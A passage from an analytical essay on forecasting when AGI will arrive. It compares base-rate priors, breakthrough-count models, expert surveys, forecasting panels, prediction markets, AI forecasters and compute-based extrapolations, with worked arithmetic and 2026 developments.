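| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson gave the most weight to the first class, which includes 11 past successes with a median completion time of 75 years. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so the cautious figure allows for that. The conjectures have the best data and, in Davidson's view, the least relevance. From all this came a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as a best guess. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful introduction to the model, gives the best guess as 4%, which is actually the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from it.)

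### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, and they had vastly faster computers. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. Under this definition, steady growth produces the same number of trials every year, and faster growth produces more.

To choose $p$ for these smaller trials, Davidson assumed that the calendar-year results were right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half typical years. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the 4% Davidson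 got from calendar years. The same calculation for the ten years from 2026 gives 5% instead of 2.6%.

Counting computing power raises the estimate further. Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. By 2020, that computing power had grown by almost 18 factors of ten from what one dollar could buy in 1956. Davidson expected between three and six more by 2036, depending on whether the largest training run would cost $100 million or $100 billion. At the upper end, the 16 years to 2036 would contain about a third as many trials as the previous 64. The central estimate was 15%, partly because Davidson gave weight to versions that count trials only from the point when computers became comparable in power to a brain.

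The lower spending figure now looks far too low. In July 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin estimated in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that investment in AI infrastructure that year was perhaps $600 billion. Someone who thinks computing power is the main driver of progress should therefore be closer to Davidson's aggressive case.

Davidson combined the three ways of counting, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that assigned a high probability to AGI before 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18% for 2036. Davidson defined AGI as a system that can perform virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is one of the more demanding definitions.

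### What the reference class decides

In a January 2023 review reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI's team rated this the best of the outside-view models they examined. Its accuracy still depends on its comparisons, and the method provides no way to choose the right ones. Davidson thought reasonable people could differ by a factor of three in either direction. Judging whether AGI is more like the steam engine or a hard theorem can therefore make a large difference. Moving from 1/300 to 1/100 raises the ten-year chance to 5.6%, while moving to 1/900 lowers it to 1.0%.

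A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested testing such choices by applying the same prior to other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, or medicine that extends life faster than people age. If the totals look absurd, $p$ is too high. Davidson included the second reference class for this reason, but put little trust in its exact numbers.

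A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went further and called the prior useless, because there is no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability of its success. Davidson answers this fairly well by treating the trials as a convenience. The formula amounts to a long-tailed distribution over the total effort AGI requires, which people can judge directly. Davidson also simulated projects that need several steps in order. These were much less likely to succeed in the early decades, but after about 50 years their yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The objection to trials therefore weakens the prior only somewhat, but the choice of reference class is still arbitrary.

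The prior's larger weakness in 2026 is that it leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI. Davidson warned that this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the AI of 2020 was nowhere near AGI. The same omission now probably makes them too low. More generally, a base rate stops applying once something changes how the work is done. Nobody could have predicted from a rate of 1/170 a year, based on human mathematicians, that AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

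### Waiting for breakthroughs

Davidson ran the simulations without assuming how many steps were left. Many forecasters have a view on that number, and it changes the shape of their timelines. Here a breakthrough means a new method without which we could never reach AGI, even with more computing power and routine refinement.

Suppose AGI needs $k$ more breakthroughs, one after another, and that researchers make them at an average rate of $r$ a year. If the chance of the next one is the same at every moment, the wait for each follows an exponential distribution, and the total wait $T$ follows a gamma distribution:

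$$P(T\le t)=1-e^{-rt}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(rt)^i}{i!}$$

The sum is the probability that fewer than $k$ breakthroughs have happened by time $t$. The table uses $r=0.3$, about one breakthrough every three years, and then doubles it. Both rates are illustrative.

| Breakthroughs needed | Median wait at $r=0.3$ | Median wait at $r=0.6$ | Chance within five years at $r=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 years | 1.2 years | 78% |
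| 2 | 5.6 years | 2.8 years | 44% |
| 3 | 8.9 years | 4.5 years | 19% |
| 1 or 3, equally likely | 5.2 years | 2.6 years | 48% |

Doubling the rate always halves the median. The median in the last row is slightly below 5.6, the average of the two medians it combines, because a median depends on the probabilities at each date and can't simply be averaged.

In Davidson's basic model, the hazard rate (the chance that AGI arrives in the next year if it hasn't already) falls with each year that passes without AGI. If AGI instead requires three more breakthroughs, and the forecaster can't see which are complete, the hazard rate starts at zero, reaches 1% after one year and 16% after ten, and keeps rising towards 30%.

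### How optimism shortens the wait

A hopeful forecaster can use this model correctly and still get a date that is much too early. Researchers often can't see the next obstacle until they have overcome the current one. If three breakthroughs are needed and a forecaster counts only the visible one, the median falls from 8.9 years to 2.3.

The rate is easy to inflate because nobody has agreed how big an advance must be to count. Someone who counts every clever training method from the past decade may get a high $r$. If they then count only the one or two enormous things that AI still can't do as the advances remaining, the two counts aren't comparable, because each of those things may require several advances of the size they counted before. Hindsight can also inflate the rate, because a list of past breakthroughs contains the ideas that worked, and few people remember the years that researchers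 spent on ideas that didn't.

The effects of these mistakes multiply. A forecaster who counts one step instead of three and also doubles the rate gets a median of 1.2 years instead of 8.9. Many past predictions of imminent AI may have gone wrong in roughly this way.

Even a careful list of the breakthroughs AGI still requires will leave out any that nobody has thought of. Suppose a researcher knows of one missing breakthrough and thinks it equally likely that the list is complete or that two more are needed. Allowing for those two raises the median time to AGI from 2.3 years to 5.2, and the time by which AGI is 90% likely from 7.7 years to 14.6. The unknown steps matter most at the late end of the distribution, where a forecaster who considers only known problems assigns almost no probability.

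Pessimists can make the opposite mistakes. A breakthrough they consider necessary may not be, and researchers may be able to work on several at once. If three breakthroughs can happen in any order, each with its own rate of 0.3 a year, the median wait for all of them is 5.3 years, compared with 8.9 if they must happen in sequence. The rate may also rise as more people, money and AI systems join the search.

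### Who thinks an idea is missing

Someone who believes that scaling and routine refinement are enough sets $k$ to zero. In that case, AGI still takes time because companies have to build the computers and improve the training, but its date depends on trends that forecasters can measure in advance.

The leading AI companies come closest to this position. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory added that the labs are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Both claims could be true even if an idea is still missing. A company may expect its automated researchers to find that idea, in which case $k$ stays the same and $r$ rises sharply.

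Wiblin argues more directly for scaling. People kept predicting, for various reasons, that AI would hit a wall, and it never did. This is good evidence against the particular walls they named, but weaker evidence that no wall exists, since progress would look much the same until AI reached one.

As recently as March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI (cited in Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). They answered before the useful coding agents of late 2025 appeared, and their answers also depend on what each of them meant by "current approaches", which could include a great deal of new training or almost none.

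Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found the start-up AMI Labs, is the most categorical sceptic. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. He wants to build world models instead, which learn how the physical world behaves and predict what their actions will do. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from these systems. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he described as predictable sequences. But a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, and no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

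The following month he supported this with arithmetic, set out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20–30 trillion tokens, or word-like pieces, of about three bytes each, which is at most around 100 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to about 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

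The sums are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Bytes measure how much data there is, not how much of it is new, and each second of what a child sees mostly repeats the second before. People born blind also grow up intelligent without any of those 100 terabytes of visual data. Leading models now learn from images and from trial and error on computers as well as from text. The driving example is stronger because it concerns something people can do and machines can't. Whether it bears on AGI depends on the definition. LEAP's test excludes physical work, so AGI could meet that test without world models even if LeCun is right about robots.

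Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks a different idea is missing. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he described 2012 to 2020 in November 2025 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He argued that more data and computing power will still help but are unlikely to repeat the leaps of the past decade, so AI is returning to an age of research. He considers it a basic flaw that models are worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. In his July 2026 comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that future AI will be extraordinarily powerful compared with anything today, but did not say how researchers will get there.

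SSI had raised $7 billion by late August 2026 without showing a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That month, a smaller lab was also rumoured to have made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. A forecaster who had thought three breakthroughs were needed and counted the rumoured one would have cut their median wait from 8.9 years to 5.6, even though no result was public.

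Andrej Karpathy has changed his mind the most visibly. In October 2025 he called AI agents slop and said they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin calls this a complete reversal. The reversal was about how useful agents are for programming, and Karpathy didn't address in his December remarks whether AGI needs new ideas.

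François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, said in 2024, before reasoning models, that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years by drawing the field into large language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived the remark. In the breakthrough model, his claim concerns $r$ as well as $k$, because if AGI needs ideas from elsewhere, moving most researchers onto language models slows the search for them. The claim is almost impossible to test, since nobody can observe what those researchers would have found.

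Money may affect judgement on both sides. LeCun and Sutskever run companies whose value depends on the leading labs having missed something, and those labs need investors to believe that more computers will pay off.

### Testing both views on 2024–2026

Reasoning training is the best candidate for a recent breakthrough. A model makes many attempts at problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and training reinforces whatever led to success. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 40 benchmarks, progress was roughly constant from 2022 to 2024 and then became two to three times faster, although Wiblin notes that other analyses of the data show less acceleration. Scaling alone would not obviously explain why the pace changed at that point. But reinforcement learning was already decades old, and labs applied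 it to language models once those models were good enough to benefit from it.

Recent advances in AI agents look much more like a continuation of earlier progress than a breakthrough. In autumn 2025, many people in the industry thought AI couldn't do significant jobs until it had continual learning, far greater reliability or a major change of design. Within two months, programmers were letting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 complete sizeable projects by itself. As far as Wiblin could tell, researchers had made no progress in that time on obstacles such as continual learning and world models. More data, computing power and reinforcement learning had made each step of a project less likely to fail.

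Simple arithmetic shows why this felt sudden. In a task of 100 steps where any error ruins the attempt, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%. A gradual improvement in single steps can make a useless agent useful within one model generation. This is strong evidence against the claim that useful coding agents needed a new idea. It shows less about AGI, because Wiblin finds that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks, where a missing idea may still matter.

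The results in mathematics are the hardest evidence for sceptics to reconcile with their view. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in the first half of 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. LeCun had already conceded mathematics to language models, but his description of it as a predictable sequence fits a school exercise better than a problem that had been unsolved since 1859. 杨 also cites a Google DeepMind paper by Tom Zahavy, who argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and need to build physical intuition in simulated worlds before they derive formulas. That argument is hard to maintain for mathematics after the Riemann proof, though it could still be true of physics.

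Proofs are unusual, however, in that a computer can check them, and reasoning training works best where answers are easy to check. The results show that current methods can produce new ideas in such fields, but not that they can do so in running a company or choosing a research direction, where feedback is slow and disputed. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, September 2026) argued that GPT-6 Astra had not yet shown open-ended invention. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was a far greater feat than anything in that model's launch, but people had chosen the problem and stated it precisely.

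Whether these were breakthroughs by the definition used here depends on whether more computing power and refinement would have achieved the same results without reasoning training. Nobody ran that experiment. Reasoning training probably qualifies as at least a modest breakthrough, and the agents and proofs seem to be mainly the result of companies scaling it up.

Whether reasoning training is called a breakthrough or a refinement matters less to a timeline than it seems to. Someone who calls it a breakthrough should count one fewer still to come, and going from three to two shortens the median wait from 8.9 years to 5.6. Someone who calls it a refinement has seen refinement achieve more than most researchers expected, and should give more weight to $k=0$, the case where AGI needs no further breakthroughs. Either way, AGI should look closer than it did in 2024. But the first forecaster should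 expect progress to slow before AGI unless researchers find something else, while the second should expect it to continue.

Believers in scaling can call any new method a refinement once it works, and sceptics can always find another ability that AI lacks, so the dispute makes progress only when someone names the missing ability, and a test for it, in advance. Chollet did this with his benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for about $26,000, using a set-up that lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. This counts in favour of scaling, because a language-model company got most of the way through a test of handling the unfamiliar. LeCun's challenge is still open. If a robot or car built on today's methods learns a new physical task about as quickly as a teenager learns to drive, he will have been wrong about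 the need for a different kind of AI.

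## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets

Specialists disagree about whether AGI needs another breakthrough, and an outsider is unlikely to work out who is right. Surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets offer an alternative by combining many people's answers, but the way they combine them can move the resulting date by decades.

### Who answers the survey

The HLMI and FAOL dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, the team looked up everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and wrote to 20,066 of them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. After a small trial comparing paid and unpaid invitations,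 the team offered everyone $50.

The 85% who did not respond might think differently. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The team also found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to take part. Grace and colleagues found that those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

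Checks like these can't rule out that people with particular views ignored the email. The mailing list also included only researchers who publish, and leading AI companies keep much of their work secret, so some of the people who knew most about the newest models were probably never invited.

### From three guesses to one curve

Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a probability with a number of years. Half of those asked about HLMI say how many years it will take to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half give the probability that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fits each person's three points with a gamma distribution, the curve that described the wait for several breakthroughs.

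A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can always pass through two of the three points but may miss the third. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who thought the milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, where the fitted curve implied 99.98%. More flexible curves avoid such errors but barely change the overall result.

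The averaging method matters much more. For each calendar year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities from all the respondents' curves. If it averaged the years themselves, a few enormous answers would dominate the result. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

Averaging forecasts also has a weakness, because a confident minority can pull the early part of the timeline forward and a sceptical minority can stretch out the late part. If five people put the chance of HLMI by 2031 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% but the average is 20%, even though four of the five put the chance at 10% or less.

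Adamczewski took the median instead, and combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one estimate. The table compares the results for 2023.

| Answers used | How they are combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

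(The FAOL median in Adamczewski's calculation is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

The headline date moves from 2047 to 2073, although no respondent changed an answer. The 80% date moves slightly earlier despite the late FAOL answers, because a median does not depend on how extreme the most sceptical answers are.

Neither analysis is clearly right. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. Combining the two questions is also awkward, because their answers contradict each other and there is no particular reason to think a date between them is correct.

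Adamczewski's other advice, to show how much the experts disagree instead of reporting a single year, is easier to accept. When they were asked about automation by 2048, the middle half of their answers ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance. The experts don't seem to realise how far apart they are. Only 10% told Grace and colleagues that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

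### Naming years or naming probabilities

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to name either years or probabilities, so the two groups should hold much the same views. Yet their raw answers differ, even before anyone fits a curve. The median respondent naming years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent naming probabilities gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The gap is wider for FAOL, where the group naming years gave a 50% chance within 70 years and the group naming probabilities gave a 10% chance within 50 years.

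Perhaps the wording of each version of the question influences the answer. Asking when HLMI will become 90% likely suggests that it eventually will, so people may name a number of years they can imagine. Asking for the chance within ten years lets a doubtful respondent write zero, and at least 15% did. People with vague views on AGI will probably be influenced by the wording, which suggests that many respondents had no settled timeline before the survey.

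### The dates since 2016

The aggregate forecast from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. A separate survey of AI researchers in late 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, as did the next ESPAI in 2022.

The forecast date had hardly moved, but the expected wait was shrinking by more than a year each year. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gave the wait as 37 years, down from 45 in 2016. (It gave the new date as 2059, which later data cleaning changed to 2060.) Someone who always thinks AGI is 45 years away will name a later year in each survey, so a steady date reflects a change of opinion.

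The date then moved 13 years earlier in one year, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the surveys. AI Impacts had also expanded its mailing list from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that expectations had moved earlier again. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, and the respondents hadn't seen the coding agents of late 2025 or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The survey is therefore better evidence of what researchers thought in 2024 than of what they think now.

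### A panel that answers again

LEAP avoids much of this delay by sending its panel new questions every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and members of the public are asked many of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, can also ask the same people again later, which helps distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who answered.

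In its eighth wave, for example, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these small rises reflect real changes of opinion, but people who stay on a panel may differ from those who leave.

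In the same wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a slightly earlier median of 2047, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

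These dates are surprisingly late compared with ESPAI's. ESPAI's published 2023 curve reached 20% in 2031, eight years before LEAP's, even though HLMI is a harder test because it includes physical work. The gap is probably partly because LEAP reports the median panellist's forecast, while ESPAI averages everyone's probabilities, which gives a confident minority more influence over the early dates.

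LEAP also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The typical expert therefore expects about twenty years between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that meets LEAP's definition of AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 could agree with the panel about programming and disagree only about what still has to happen before AGI.

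LEAP's experts also disagree widely, which a median doesn't show. When they estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. All of the AGI forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof, so the panel's views may have changed a good deal since May.

### Betting on AGI

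A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 30 cents, people usually read the price as a 30% chance, because anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying. Metaculus users submit probabilities or whole distributions instead of betting. The site combines these forecasts and awards points for accuracy once a question settles.

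Questions on both kinds of site need an outcome that someone can check. Alexander points out that a market can handle only observable events, because otherwise no one could determine whom to pay. He also complains that the questions cover a small range of popular subjects and that who wins often depends on technicalities in the rules.

Metaculus defines AGI with lists of tests because people would argue over whether "AI can do most useful mental work" had come true. This tends to make the forecast date earlier, because tests are easiest to write for abilities that are easy to measure, and developers also find those easiest to train. The lists leave out work that is hard to turn into a benchmark, such as running a project for a year or dealing with an angry customer, so AI can pass every test before it can do those jobs.

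A narrow list of requirements can also make the date later. No company has much commercial reason to build one system that passes every part of Metaculus's weaker test, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question could stay open for years after AI became able to pass the test, because nobody had tried to build such a system.

In early December 2026, the median for Metaculus's stronger test was April 2030, twenty years before LEAP's median for AGI. Differences between the tests account for some of that gap. The seven months between the forecasts and the kind of people who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus may also contribute. Asking both groups the same question at the same time would show how much each factor matters, but nobody has done so.

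Prediction markets that use real money work badly for distant dates, although the money should encourage people to think harder. Suppose a market asks whether AGI will arrive within 20 years, and "no" costs 50 cents. A sceptic who buys it has to wait 20 years for a dollar. The same 50 cents in a savings account at 4% interest would grow to $1.10, so the sceptic shouldn't buy even if certain of being right. With a ten-year deadline, the savings would grow to 74 cents, and the sceptic would need to be more than 74% sure. With a one-year deadline, the sceptic would need to be only a little more than 52% sure.

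Long-term questions therefore attract little money, and their prices can stay wrong. In the 20-year market, betting on "no" isn't worthwhile until the price of "no" falls below 46 cents, so sceptics have no reason to correct a "yes" price of 50 or even 54 cents. People who bet on "yes" have a shorter wait because they can collect as soon as AGI arrives, and this pushes the "yes" price up. A platform can mostly fix the problem by paying interest on stakes.

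Some of the people most confident of early AGI have little reason to buy a contract that pays only if it arrives, which also pushes the price down. They think AGI may kill everyone, or make the world so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. Paying interest on their stake doesn't change this. The price of a distant AGI contract is therefore a poor guide to what its traders believe.

Metaculus users don't tie up any money, so neither problem affects them directly. But a forecast about 2050 won't get its final score until 2050, so their incentive is also weak.

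### AI forecasters

In 2026, AI systems became roughly as good as skilled humans at answering ordinary forecasting questions. These systems usually combine language models with software that searches for news and divides a question into parts. They can answer in minutes at little cost, whereas a team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares human and AI forecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model. By July 2026, several systems, the best of them from the start-up Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

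The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute estimated statistically how they would have done on the newer questions. It warns that such estimates become less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Half of the controversy is about what the questions measure. Some come from data such as share prices, where looking up past figures helps a lot. Others come from prediction markets, and on these Cassi's system scored better than the superforecasters' median. The institute thought this especially significant because market questions often require judgement about new events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that many market questions are data questions too, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The example is fair, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in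 the answer.

The company's more serious objection is that AI systems may just copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and the answers of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse on those questions than the price they had been given, and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and the two may well be equally good.

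Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so the humans could still have had a real lead. The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance, though the four best individual forecasters that season were all human.

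Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. Rankings in such contests can mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a bot Metaculus built from Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in spring, but 33rd of 54 among people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

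None of this shows that AI can forecast AGI. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the winner of the next election in Nepal as a typical Cup question. Elections happen often, polls exist, and the result is known within months. Forecasts of AGI have none of these advantages. According to Alexander, the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, just as the best humans have.

An AI system asked for an AGI date will also find Metaculus, LEAP and *AI 2027* in its search results, and its answer will probably be a mixture of them. That answer may be a sensible summary, but averaging it with Metaculus and LEAP counts the same opinions twice.

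### Combining sources that share information

Suppose a reasonable starting estimate is a 20% chance of AGI by 2035. Two forecasters each study some evidence and end up at 50%. Both have gone from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, so each found evidence that quadrupled the odds of AGI by 2035.

If they studied the same evidence, the right combined forecast is 50%. If their evidence was entirely separate, both pieces should count, and the odds become

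$$\frac{1}{4}\times 4\times 4=4$$

which is an 80% chance. The same two forecasts can therefore justify 50% or 80%, depending on what the forecasters had read. Averaging is right when they share everything and too cautious when they share nothing. People who forecast AGI mostly look at the same benchmarks and read one another, so the truth is probably much closer to the average. Thousands of survey responses are certainly not thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

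Shared information also changes how much weight each source deserves. Suppose sources $A$ and $B$ each estimate a date without a consistent bias, with typical errors of $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ years, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The most accurate weighted average gives $A$ the weight

$$w_A=\frac{\sigma_B^2-\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

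and $B$ the rest. If the errors are 8 and 10 years and unrelated, $A$ should get 61% of the weight. At a correlation of 0.5 it should get 71%, and at 0.8 it should get all of it. $B$ is only slightly less accurate, but by then it adds nothing that $A$ doesn't already contain. A bot that copies a market price with small mistakes is an extreme case.

No one can measure these errors for AGI dates yet. A rough substitute is to group sources that rely on the same information, average within each group, and then average the groups. Suppose LEAP's forecast implies a 15% chance of AGI by 2035, Metaculus gives 60%, and three AI forecasters that have read the Metaculus page also give 60%. The plain average of the five is 51%. If Metaculus and the AI forecasters count as one source, the average falls to 37.5%. This method requires first converting the forecasts to the same definition of AGI and removing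 conditions such as LEAP's "before 2100", which may change the result more than any choice of weights.

The kind of average matters most when someone is nearly certain. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. Some researchers prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. With this method, the same change lowers the average from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't apply it to ESPAI, because in almost any year many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and one such answer forces the result to the same extreme. The method also gives overconfident people more influence.

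Adding more sources can make a forecast worse. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus can tell which bots are good because the questions they answer settle every few months. AGI forecasts can't be checked that soon, so someone combining them has to choose sources by their methods and their records on nearer questions.

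## Extrapolating compute and task length

Forecasters who don't want to rely on opinion can extend a measured trend. They need a quantity that grows steadily, a level of it that would be enough for AGI, and some reason to think the growth will continue. The best-known forecast of this kind in 2020 used computing power. More recent ones often use the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### Comparing computers with brains

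In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, using the brain, the only working example of general intelligence, to estimate how much computation the training would take.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was about $10^{15}$ operations a second. A person has lived about $10^9$ seconds by the age of 32, so growing into a capable adult takes roughly

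$$10^{15}\times 10^{9}=10^{24}\text{ operations}$$

If AI learned as efficiently as a child, this much computation would be enough to train it. But the language model GPT-3 took about a third of that amount to train in 2020 and was far from transformative. Cotra gave this estimate only 5% of the weight. At the other extreme, developers might have to repeat all of evolution, which Cotra estimated would take about $10^{41}$ operations.

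Most of the weight went to estimates in between, which treat the AI as a neural network of roughly the brain's size:

$$\text{training compute}=\text{operations per second}\times\text{seconds per example}\times\text{number of examples}$$

The middle term is how long the AI has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. That might be a second for predicting the next word and months for running a company. Making this period a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times as much compute, so the estimate depends heavily on whether AI can learn to handle long projects by training on short tasks.

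Cotra then projected that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. She projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit. Together, these projections implied a 50% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by around 2050.

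The assumption about algorithms was the clearest mistake. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) assumes an even faster improvement, fivefold a year. Under Cotra's trends for the years after 2025, the effective computing power a developer can afford grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a millionfold shortfall takes 15 years to close. Changing only the algorithmic halving time to eight months cuts this to about eight years.

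Cotra's projected trend in the price of compute was much closer to the actual one. Wiblin estimates that the price fell by around 30% a year over the past decade, which halves it in about two years. The price can still rise temporarily. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the cost of renting an H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by half because demand grew faster than supply.

In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed sufficient, and developers might be able to train it mainly on short tasks. This changed the estimate of how much training compute is required, which cannot be determined from trends in prices or spending. Under the original trends, a requirement a thousand times smaller brings the date forward by almost eight years.

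### Timing tasks on people

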